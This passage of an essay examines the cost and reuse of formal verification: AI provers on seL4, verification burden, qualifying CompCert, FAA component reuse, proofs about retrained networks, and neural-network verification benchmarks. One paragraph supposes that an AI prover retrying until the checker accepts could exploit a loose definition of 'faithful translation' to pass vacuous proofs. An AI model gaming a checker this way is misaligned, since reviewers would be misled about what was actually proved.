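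In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI prover on theorems from seL4 itself. They trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, leaving out the proofs of the test theorems. Each step came with an explanation of what it did and why. The trained model, AutoReal-Prover, had to write each proof in full, without trying out steps in Isabelle along the way. It proved 51.67% of the 660 test theorems.

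The best earlier result on seL4 was by GPT-4, which proved 27.06% of 340 theorems. AutoReal-Prover was tested on a different set, so the two systems' percentages aren't strictly comparable. AutoReal-Prover also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects unrelated to seL4, which suggests that it learned more than one team's way of writing proofs.

Although the model proved 51.67% of the test theorems, it would probably have saved less than half of seL4's 20 person-years. With each theorem, it received the relevant definitions and the smaller lemmas that people had already proved. One test theorem, for example, states that every capability returned by a certain lookup has a matching entry in the kernel's tables. The model was given the lookup's definition and a general lemma about going through lists, and only had to combine them. In the original project, much of the effort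 went into discovering which invariants and lemmas the proof needed. The theorems that the model failed on are presumably also harder than the ones it proved.

The model is small enough to run on a company's own hardware, which helps niche developers. A hospital supplier, for example, could use it without sending confidential code elsewhere or paying for access to the best models. It is less clear whether a proof half-finished by a small model costs less than one finished by a large model, because someone still has to complete the first proof.

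### Reuse, and proofs that are hard to reuse

The textbook project also shows that AI proving depends on splitting up the work. Over 90% of the statements relied on earlier ones. When Theorem asked a model to translate a statement and everything it depended on in a single run, success became about three times rarer with each additional dependency, so five more dependencies would make it about 243 times rarer. With more than nine, the models never succeeded.

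Theorem responded by giving the model the dependencies it had already translated and proved, so each run dealt with only one new statement. Lean and Rocq then checked that the pieces fitted together. Leroy drew the same lesson from CompCert's compilation passes, and it applies to a specialised system built from small modules much as it does to a textbook.

Models of computers are even easier to reuse than lemmas. The same processor model works for a messaging app and a dosing tool. Aeneas automatically translates programs written in a large part of Rust into Lean, so Rust programmers who use it don't have to model each program by hand.

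AI-written proofs may be hard to reuse, however. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026) summarises a study that compared 192 main theorems from OpenAI's agents with those from 51 human-led projects. The agents' proofs were roughly twenty times as long for statements of similar length. The agents wrote out in full arguments that people would have split into named lemmas, and both people and agents were less likely to build on such proofs. This is only weak evidence about software, because an AI model wrote the summary and the theorems are mathematical. But a developer who changes the dosing tool every few months has reason to care whether its 750,000 lines of proof have any structure that would survive a change.

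### Verification burden

The essay *please measure verification burden* asks researchers to report how much more it costs to prove a program correct than to write it:

$$\text{verification burden} = \frac{\text{cost of proving the program}}{\text{cost of writing it}}$$

Both costs in the ratio can be measured in tokens, computing time, working hours or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both. The seL4 kernel took 11 person-years to prove and 2.2 to build, which gives a burden of 5. Theorem estimates that doing the textbook by hand would take 2.5 years of proof and three months of translation, which gives a burden of 10.

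According to the essay, people in the field have wanted this number for decades and have mostly guessed it. A manager at a company that sells proofs may take the time the client spent writing the program and multiply it by some factor. These estimates rest on anecdotes and have enormous margins of error.

AI should make measurement easier, since a computer can count tokens exactly, but few projects report the ratio. For an existing library like libexpat, nobody knows how much work the code took, because volunteers wrote it over many years. When an agent writes a program and its proof together, as in Yao's tests, it is hard to separate the tokens spent on each. A complete figure would also have to include failed runs and the hours people spent on the specification, which projects have little incentive to report. Even complete figures are comparable only if the proofs cover similar properties,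 since proving that a program never crashes will have a lower burden than proving that it does what it should.

AI can also lower the break-even count without changing the burden, the ratio of proof cost to programming cost. Suppose the dosing tool once cost $500,000 to write and $2.5 million to prove, and AI cuts both to a hundredth, $5,000 and $25,000. The break-even count falls a hundredfold and each of the forty hospitals pays $625 for the proof, but the burden is still 5. A developer that proves its tool still spends six times as much as rivals that don't, so if it competes with them on price, it may well skip the proof even though the hospitals would gain from it. It would change its mind only if proving got cheaper faster than programming did, or if the hospitals demanded proofs.

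### What people still have to check

The verification of Signal in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much people still have to read. Its 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of prover agents worked alone. The researchers accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.

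Someone has to trust those 26,000 lines. Reading them once at a hypothetical 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours, or about $30,000 of expert time at seL4 rates. That is more than the cost of a whole no-crash proof in the middle row of the table. Part of the reading cost is shared, because another app on the same processor could use the same definitions of the processor's instructions.

The reader is looking for subtle mistakes, such as *vacuous* theorems, which are true for reasons unrelated to whether the program is right. These are easy to write by accident. Theorem ran into this problem when deciding what counts as a faithful translation. Under one natural definition, two statements are equivalent if a proof of either can be turned into a proof of the other. That makes all true statements equivalent, so "True" would be a faithful translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem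 therefore had to require that the parts of the two statements match as well. A person would be unlikely to exploit the looser definition, but an AI that keeps trying until the checker accepts something could easily do so.

Proofs about loops can also mislead. Runtime Verification, the company that Tolmach and Klaus write for, has been using AI to verify a piece of the Linux kernel that once contained a serious security flaw. Its main technique for loops proves that the result is right if the loop ends. That claim is trivially true of a loop that never ends, so the team needed a second technique to prove that the loop does end. Without such a proof, a guard on an infusion pump could be "verified" never to approve an excessive dose because it froze and never approved anything. The company has a checked proof of the part related to the flaw, but it still has to prove four lemmas to complete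 the full theorem.

Sometimes a theorem is correct but covers less than people assume. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a partnership with Nethermind's verification team to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube. SP1 runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, and each chip is a piece of mathematics that checks one kind of operation, such as addition. Seven months later, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained how a system with verified chips could have a bug. The verification had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of SP1. A customer who read the announcement quickly could have thought it covered the whole system.

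Stating the right property also requires knowing the rules of the business. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain design. The theorem fits in a sentence: any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fees. But the design normally makes accounts keep a reserve, with an exception that lets an account empty itself if it has not delegated control and has made no recent request to do so. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less useful. A current model might do it in a day, but somebody had to design the exception and decide that it was acceptable. Hospitals have many similar exceptions, and many are not written down.

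### Which terms have fallen

The fixed cost in the break-even formula now makes more sense as a sum of separate costs:

$$F = F_{\text{proof}} + F_{\text{spec}} + F_{\text{model}}$$

The first term has fallen greatly for properties that AI provers handle well, perhaps from millions of dollars to thousands. The cost of the model has fallen mainly because projects can share one. Specifications are cheap when the property is generic, such as not crashing or behaving like an older version of the same program. For Theorem, people had to define a faithful translation once, and a program then generated all 1,276 specifications. Specifying a generic property costs no more for a niche system than for a popular one. Properties specific to one kind of system, such as who may open a patient's chart in an emergency, have become only a little cheaper to specify.

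There is less evidence about *R*, the cost of repairing a proof after a change. Sergey's experience suggests that models are good at repairs, and a developer could instead generate a new proof for a few thousand dollars. But nobody in these projects has yet maintained a large AI-written proof through years of changes, so the saving is still a guess, though a reasonable one. The yearly cost per deployment, *m*, has not fallen, because none of this work checks whether a particular hospital's computers match the model.

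The benefit of a proof, *d·L*, may have risen or fallen. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, which makes any remaining bugs more dangerous. This could matter most for niche software, which attackers used to ignore. But AI also helps defenders fix bugs without a finished proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to formalise part of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. As they point out, the fixes don't show that the code is correct. But the fixes do remove some of the failures that a proof would have prevented, so finishing the proof is worth less to whoever is paying for it.

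Suppose the forty hospitals spend $60,000, or three person-months, on specifying the dosing tool's access control and reviewing the specification, and $10,000 on tokens for the proof. With a borrowed model of the processor, each hospital would pay $1,750, compared with $100,000 at the original price of $4 million. Better provers could save each hospital at most another $250, because it would still owe $1,500 for the specification and review even if the tokens were free.

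## Whether a proof carries over to another deployment

A proof is more worthwhile for a widely used system because developers pay for it once and it covers every identical copy. But deployments are rarely identical. Hospitals, for example, buy different computers, plug different devices into them, and may each retrain a model on their own patients' data. Some of these differences take a few hours of proof work to address, while others require starting the proof again.

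### Another processor

Each seL4 proof covers one *configuration*, which is one type of processor, usually on a particular board, with particular settings. The kernel runs in many more configurations than anyone has verified. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two proofs from 2026 announced in the Foundation's *seL4 News*, and with Heiser's blog post *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. Integrity, the counterpart of confidentiality, means that programs can't change data they have no right to change.

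| Configuration | C code matches the specification | Security proofs | Proof about the compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality (2026) | None listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Integrity, confidentiality | Yes |
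| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | None listed | None listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes (2026) | None listed | None listed |
| Several processor cores | In progress, due 2028 | None | None |

The fast path is separately optimised code for the most common messages between programs. Even small differences in settings can affect which proofs a kernel has. The kernel for another 32-bit Arm board, the IMX8MM-EVK, has floating-point support switched on, and only its C code has been proved correct. If a hospital moved its infusion pump from a Sabre Lite board to an x86 computer, it would still have a proof that the C code is correct, but no proof that one program can't read another's data.

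When a new board uses a familiar processor, sometimes only a few hardware constants change, and adjusting the proof takes hours or days. Even so, of the 32 platforms that ran seL4 in 2023, only 6 had verification support, according to seL4 Foundation slides, and each new one needed a proof update. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, counted 18 of 32 a year later. By 2025 every Arm board on the seL4 Foundation list had verification support, but only one of the five RISC-V boards did.

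Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, is now automating this work. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*, people should be able to port the proofs to new platforms without verification experts by late 2027. Automation is a way to turn a per-deployment cost into a fixed cost, and it seems to be working. Some per-deployment cost will remain, however. The seL4 Foundation's *Platform ports* warns that maintaining each platform, including checking its proofs, has an ongoing cost.

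Carrying a proof over to a new type of processor is much harder. The seL4 team announced the proof of the C code for RISC-V in June 2020. *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates the binary proof to May 2021, the integrity proof to July and the confidentiality proof to December. For 64-bit Arm, the proof of the C code was complete by 2024, and the confidentiality proof followed in 2026.

Carrying a proof over to another processor is difficult partly because processors keep information in different places. On 64-bit Arm, values used by a virtual machine or a floating-point calculation can stay in the processor's registers after the kernel switches to another program. A confidentiality proof has to show that the next program can't read them. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that this required new proof techniques, because the earlier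 security proofs covered only objects in memory.

These dates probably overstate the labour, because some of the work had to wait for funding. In 2022, Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* listed funding for the invariants on 64-bit Arm, but none yet for the two main correctness proofs or the security proofs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later supported the 64-bit Arm work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is supporting the port of the real-time version to 64-bit Arm, and Germany's Cyberagentur is paying for multicore verification.

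All three are government bodies concerned with security, so the order in which processors got their proofs may reflect what governments needed at least as much as how many copies of seL4 run on each. But wide reuse still matters to the people doing the work. By March 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, and Heiser wrote in *IEEE Reliability Magazine* that month that only a highly reusable product can justify so much effort.

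### Real-time scheduling and multiple cores

The infusion pump needs the real-time version of seL4. That version has only about 15% more code than the ordinary one, but the team finished the first of two main proof steps in January 2022 and did not finish the proof of the C code, for RISC-V, until 2026.

McInerney describes one of the obstacles. The kernel stores a program's time allowance as a list of slices, and the first slice must be at least twice as long as the kernel's own worst-case running time. If it is shorter, a loop merges it with the slices that follow until it is long enough. To prove that the loop ends, the team had to prove a new invariant for the whole system, that every program's total allowance meets the same minimum.

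A kernel running on several cores breaks a more basic assumption. The main proof treats each kernel operation as if nothing else could change the kernel's data until the operation finishes. With two cores, one operation can interrupt another at any step. If each takes ten steps, they can interleave in

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

different orders, and a proof has to cover all of them.

The existing multicore version of seL4 avoids most of this by using a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time. A proof would still have to cover the lock and anything that runs outside it. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the summit abstracts that the lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations.

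Heiser and others now favour a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, each with its own memory. Each copy behaves much like the single-core kernel that the team has already verified, so the team mostly has to show that the copies can't interfere with each other. The roadmap gives the third quarter of 2028 for these proofs, 19 years after the original proof. Until then, a hospital that wants a verified kernel has to run it on a single core.

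There is good evidence that it matters whether a deployment stays within what the proof covers. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, no one has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Defects have been found in the multicore version, in other unverified configurations, and in the unverified parts of verified ones. A 2026 release of seL4 fixed more of these defects, some of which Anthropic had reported.

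### The same machine at another site

Even if all forty hospitals buy the same board and use the same verified configuration, they still have some checking to do. June Andronick of Proofcraft warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that building a system on a verified seL4 configuration doesn't make the whole system verified, and stresses system design and initialisation. If an engineer at one hospital mistakenly gives the AI a channel straight to the pump's driver, the kernel will let the AI use it.

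Attached devices can also fall outside the proof. Many can write to memory directly, and none of the verified configurations accounts for the hardware that restricts where they write. A hospital that adds a network card must therefore show separately that the card can't overwrite the guard's memory. Debugging interfaces are outside the proofs too.

### What a verified compiler left its user to do

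The CompCert compiler shows how these checks work in a regulated industry. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how MTU Friedrichshafen adopted the compiler. MTU makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants, and a plant may depend on these engines to power its cooling systems if the grid fails. MTU used the compiler for the engines' control software, but first had to *qualify* it, which meant showing that it was fit for such a critical job.

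MTU's usual strategy relies on evidence that the toolmaker followed a structured process, that users have had good experience with the tool, and that the tool passes validation tests. The proof greatly strengthened the case for CompCert, but it covered only the middle of the path from source code to running program:

| Step | Who or what does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the C files | GCC, an ordinary compiler | Tests chosen to cover the C features that MTU allows |
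| Translate C to assembly | CompCert | The proof, plus a public test suite for the unproved parts of the parser |
| Produce the executable | GCC | Valex, a tool that compares the executable with CompCert's output |

The proof also doesn't cover programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, such as one that writes past the end of an array. MTU therefore used an analyser called Astrée to prove that its own code never does this. It had to qualify Astrée and Valex as well. MTU's coding rules limited programmers to a simple subset of C. A tool could check more than 85% of those rules, and people had to check the rest.

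CompCert also didn't support a feature that MTU had used for handling interrupts, so engineers rewrote that part by hand in assembly language, which the compiler's proof doesn't cover. MTU then had to test the finished software in a simulator before using it on a real engine.

All of this was worthwhile for MTU. New bugs occasionally surfaced in its old compiler, and each led to an evaluation and sometimes to changes in the code and review checklists. MTU had also kept that compiler's optimisations off to reduce risk. With CompCert it could use optimisations, and the calculated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%. The break-even formula leaves out this gain because it counts only the failures that a proof prevents.

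Another company that adopts CompCert inherits the proof and can use the same tools. But it has to run Valex on its own executable, run Astrée on its own code, and choose tests that match its own coding rules. It must rerun at least Valex and Astrée whenever its program changes.

Qualifying CompCert for another industry took much longer. MTU completed its qualification in 2017, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, but AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did not qualify it for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft until 2026. The CompCert project called this work, done with guidance from Airbus, "a huge effort", even though the proof had existed for well over a decade.

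Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that the new qualification lets aircraft developers replace some tests of the compiled program with proofs about its source code. AbsInt sells a kit that is meant to make later qualifications cheaper. If the kit works as advertised, some of the large effort behind this qualification will not have to be repeated for later ones.

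### Reusing evidence from one aircraft to the next

Aviation has formal rules about which evidence carries over. Before 2004, developers who wanted to reuse software across projects had to resubmit their evidence or trace it back to an earlier approval and justify its use again. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes these earlier arrangements as informal and variable, with each FAA office handling its own cases. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) offered a standard route for reusing components such as operating systems and software libraries. The rules apply to conventional evidence and make no special provision for proofs, but a verified kernel would raise the same questions about reuse.

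The FAA accepts a component only as part of a real project, such as the approval of an aircraft or a piece of equipment. For each objective in DO-178B, the predecessor of today's DO-178C, the developer states how much *credit* it is asking for:

- **Full credit** means that the component's evidence meets the objective and the aircraft maker need do nothing more.
- **Partial credit** means that the aircraft maker has to complete the work.
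- **No credit** means that the aircraft maker has to meet the objective itself.

The developer must also list its assumptions, such as which compiler and compiler options the aircraft maker will use. If the aircraft maker doesn't meet these assumptions, it loses the credit.

Once the first project succeeds, the FAA writes an acceptance letter. Another aircraft maker can then use the unchanged component within the letter's limits, and the FAA won't normally review its requirements, design and code again. That company may not need to see all of this evidence, since the developer can leave some of it with a third party.

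However, the FAA states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other, and each aircraft maker has to produce a good deal of new evidence. It must confirm the developer's assumptions and test the component together with its own hardware and software. It has to analyse timing, memory use and the flow of data between components, and check that a fault in one part can't spread to another. It must also run tests on the aircraft itself, on the ground and in flight, and look into any problems earlier users had.

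Changing the component voids the letter. The developer must analyse what the change could affect, redo the relevant work and get the new version accepted in another project. A safety order against any system that contains the component may also end the component's reusable status for everyone. Wide use spreads the cost of the evidence but also creates more ways for the evidence to become invalid.

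The FAA expects the first customer to spend more than it would on a component for its own use, which gives that customer a reason not to go first. Later customers get most of the benefit, so the developer may have to offer the first one a discount.

A proof would strengthen the evidence that can be reused in another deployment, but most of the work that must be redone for each deployment would remain. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* claims that seL4's proofs exceed the development requirements at the strictest levels of several standards, but acknowledges that they don't satisfy every objective for a product. The Foundation also knows of nobody who has qualified Isabelle itself for a DO-178C certification.

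Good design can limit how much of a system each change affects. In the summit abstracts, Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes control systems for power and transport, describes a platform that uses seL4 to isolate safety functions from other software. ABB could then update the other software, as new European security rules require, with as little recertification as possible.

### Another version of a network

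The guarantees in these examples carry over because the verified program stays the same. Retraining a network changes the program, and since a proof about a trained network is a calculation with particular weights, new weights require a new calculation.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose it suggests a dose in milligrams from a patient's body weight *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

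$$h = \max(0,\ 2x - 1), \qquad \text{dose} = 5 + 4h$$

Since *h* is never more than 1, the dose is never more than 9, which is below a ceiling of 10. If retraining changes the 2 to 2.4, *h* can reach 1.4 and the dose can reach 10.6, so the theorem is false. If the 2 becomes 2.1, the theorem is still true because the dose stays below 9.5, but the old proof doesn't establish it.

#### What survives fine-tuning

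A more general proof about this network could have held after retraining. If *w* replaces the 2, the highest dose is 4*w* + 1 for any *w* of at least 1, which stays within the ceiling as long as *w* is no more than 2.25. Each hospital could then retrain *w* on its own patients' data and check only that it hadn't passed 2.25.

A network's property is certain to survive fine-tuning only if it holds for every set of weights that the fine-tuning could produce. Some properties hold for all weights. For example, if the network's last step caps every dose at 10, training cannot produce a higher one. Proofs about the serving software also survive, since they don't depend on particular weights.

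A proof about the base model's learned behaviour can't rule out that fine-tuning will produce weights that make the network suggest a lethal dose, if such weights exist. The hospital can limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights, but in a deep network the safe distance may be too small to be useful. If each of ten later layers can double a difference, a change of 0.001 near the start could alter the output by about 1.

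Comparing the two networks directly can be easier. If someone proves that the new network's dose never differs from the old one's by more than 0.5 mg, the old limit of 9 mg rises to 9.5 mg, and the ceiling still holds. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a family of methods that exploit the similar structure of two networks in this way, and notes that they can help after fine-tuning. Each version still needs a new proof, but that proof may be much easier.

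#### Reusing part of the work

Even when the old proof no longer applies, the search that produced it can be useful. Many networks are built from units like *h*, which are either off (at zero) or on. A verifier that can't settle a question for all inputs at once splits it into two cases, one with a chosen unit off and one with it on, and keeps splitting until it can settle every case. These splits form a tree. If the tree ends in 1,000 cases, the verifier made 999 splits and attempted 1,999 calculations.

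*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the old tree of cases when the network changes. If the old tree ended in 1,000 cases, the verifier can go straight to them and skip the 999 failed attempts that led there. That alone can at most halve the number of calculations, because the verifier still has to settle each final case with the new weights. Larger savings require learning which of the old splits were useful and dropping the rest.

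*Proof transfer*, from earlier work by Ugare and others, takes a different shortcut. The verifier picks a layer in the middle of the network and records a region of values from which the remaining layers always give a safe answer. For a slightly different network, it checks that the region is still safe, and can then stop following any set of inputs once the whole set lands inside the region. *Shared Certificates* applies the same idea to different inputs of a single network, such as many small alterations to one scan. It reports speed-ups and predicts that the potential gains will grow as larger networks become verifiable.

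*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites further extensions of these methods, including one that uses the potential for counterexamples to guide incremental verification. Another applies to *randomised smoothing*, which gives a statistical guarantee by running a network on many noisy copies of an input. All of these methods depend on the new network resembling the old one, so a hospital that retrains its network from scratch may be unable to reuse any of the earlier proof.

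### One guard or 480 network proofs

The earlier formula for each site's share divided the fixed cost *F* and the cost of repairs *kR* among all *n* sites, then added the site's own checks, *D*. That works only if the sites share one version. If each hospital retrains its own network, nobody else can use the new proof, and the share becomes

$$\frac{F}{n} + kR + D$$

The following figures are illustrative and cover three years. Suppose a guard that enforces a dose ceiling costs $60,000 to specify and prove, plus $10,000 for each of two later changes, and each hospital spends $2,000 checking its own equipment. For the network, suppose the specification and tools cost $60,000, each hospital's checks cost $2,000, and each proof costs $5,000. Quarterly retraining means 12 proofs per version, or 480 if forty hospitals each have their own version.

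| Number of hospitals | Guard, cost per hospital | One shared network, cost per hospital | Separate networks, cost per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $82,000 | $122,000 | $122,000 |
| 40 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $63,500 |
| 4,000 | $2,020 | $2,030 | $62,015 |

Expanding from 40 hospitals to 4,000 halves the cost per hospital of the guard but reduces the cost per hospital of separate networks by only about 2%, because nearly all of the networks' cost recurs at every site.

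Incremental methods would help but would not change this pattern. If they halved the cost of each proof, each of the forty hospitals would pay $33,500. To bring that down to the guard's $4,000, they would have to cut the cost of each proof by a factor of 120. The cost comparison also leaves out a possible advantage of verifying the network. A proof might show that small errors in a patient's recorded weight never change the dose by much, which no ceiling can guarantee.

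Systems with many users can also face these costs. If the mail assistant's maker fine-tuned a separate network for each of its four million users every quarter, proofs at the same price would cost $60,000 per user over three years, compared with less than two cents per user if everyone shared one network.

The forty hospitals could get most of the same saving by sharing a network and giving it their local guidelines as input, instead of training the guidelines into the weights. One proof would then cover all of them, but it would have to hold for every guideline that any hospital might enter.

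## Which AI systems have been verified so far

The neural networks that verification researchers have studied most belong to an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has only about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody has proved anything useful about how the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini behave, although they are among the most widely used AI systems.

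### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another comes near. Its designers first calculated the best advice for a huge range of situations and stored the results in a table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the table at over 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how neural networks can approximate the table in a thousandth of the space. In the paper's simulations, the networks even made the system safer and more efficient.

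The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft are too close in height. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The prototype issues the advisory with the lowest score.

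Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which also give advice for all the situations between the ones tested. They wrote ten properties and tried to prove them with a new solver called Reluplex. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for carrying on stays below a threshold | True of 41 networks; out of time on 4 |
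| In similar conditions, carrying on never gets the worst score | True of 1 network, false of 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never to carry on (two versions) | True of all 42 networks tried, for both versions |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | True of the 1 network tried |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tried |
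| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is to carry on or repeat it | False of the 1 network tried |

The 35 failures on the second property were acceptable because the specification was stricter than it needed to be. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the danger is far away.

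#### How a solver splits the problem

Each unit in these networks is either off or on, like the one in the earlier dosing network. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the rest is linear arithmetic, and a standard method can quickly find the highest possible output. The problem is hard because the states depend on the input.

Suppose a dosing network with two such units computes

$$\text{dose} = 5 + 4\max(0,\ 2x-1) + 3\max(0,\ 1-2x)$$

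for *x* between 0 and 1, and the hospital wants a proof that the dose never exceeds 10 mg. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a solver that looks at the units separately can conclude only that the dose is at most 12. It therefore splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, *x* is at least a half, the second unit contributes nothing, and the dose is at most 9. If it is off, the dose is at most 8. The ceiling holds in both cases.

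Here one split settled both units. In the worst case, each split settles only one unit, so *n* units produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which would give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no solver can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

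Real networks are usually much easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex lets units break the max rule while it searches for an input that violates the property. It repairs these units one by one and splits on a unit only after five repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, one property took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits for a single network.

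The best recent solvers calculate rough upper and lower limits for every unit, layer by layer, on a graphics processor. They split the problem into cases only where these limits are too loose to settle the question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Each took at most about two minutes, and many took about two seconds. The property was true in 139 combinations and false in 47.

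The ACAS Xu networks probably became the standard test because they were hard but feasible to verify. Their properties were also meaningful to engineers, and Katz and colleagues put their solver and experiments online, so later teams could compare results directly. Three more of the competition's 30 tests are built partly or wholly from these networks.

This work hasn't shown that the prototype is safe, because each property concerns a single piece of advice, and advice that looks reasonable at every moment could still lead to a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found the prototype unsafe by analysing the advice and the aircraft's movements together. Cofer (2023) describes another failure, in which a solver found that a collision-avoidance network didn't turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

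### How large a network can be

The competition's largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. These are the results of the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, on some of the tests:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
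| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. The tool proved all eighteen properties tested on VGG-16, the largest network, but left many properties of much smaller networks undecided. Each VGG-16 property states that the network's classification of a particular image stays the same when certain pixels change slightly. Some allow only one pixel to change, which leaves the solver little to explore. The eighteen proofs don't show that the network recognises objects correctly in general.

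The transformer results are the most relevant to language models, which have the same basic design. The networks in this test were made unusually shallow and narrow, and one standard component was replaced with another. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Although the properties allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range, the winning verifier couldn't prove or disprove 77 of the 200 properties.

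A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. This could be an advance, but the test would catch few false proofs, because its designers had removed most images for which the property was false. On other tests, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, made at least one such mistake. When a tool reports that a property is true, it usually doesn't supply a proof that a small, independent program can check, as Isabelle does for seL4. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run on rounded numbers. Most of these results are therefore not quite formal verification by the strict standard of seL4.

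AI is reducing the work needed to build the solvers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, while the winner settled 3,164.

### What people have proved about language models

Llama-2-70B, an old language model, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16 and 900,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. Many newer models are bigger.

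A few properties hold for a model of any size. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example that the probabilities a model assigns to tokens lie between 0 and 1. This follows from how the last step calculates them, whatever the weights. It does not show whether the model gives good advice.

Research on more informative properties has reached GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change by tiny amounts. At one size of change, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor, and it wrongly certified some cases when that factor was 1.5. A search found no such errors when the factor was 2, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that there are none.

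*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a strict proof at GPT-2's scale for the task of closing quotation marks. However, the proof covers only a declared set of inputs, and it applies to a specially built circuit rather than the mechanism that GPT-2 learned. In October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* still described an "urgent need" for ways to verify how language models behave.

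Another kind of proof is meant to show which model a company ran, not how that model behaves. A company that sells access to a model could secretly run a cheaper one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) develops cryptographic proofs that help customers check which computation the company ran, and tries them on models as large as Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. A hospital could use such a proof to confirm that it got the model it paid for, but the proof would not show whether the model suggests lethal doses.

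### What people are verifying around them

The software that runs a language model is a more promising target. Donaldson's Keystone project, which has just begun, aims to verify that software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the project under a 2026 call for security-critical components that are ready for real use and have machine-checked proofs of their key properties.

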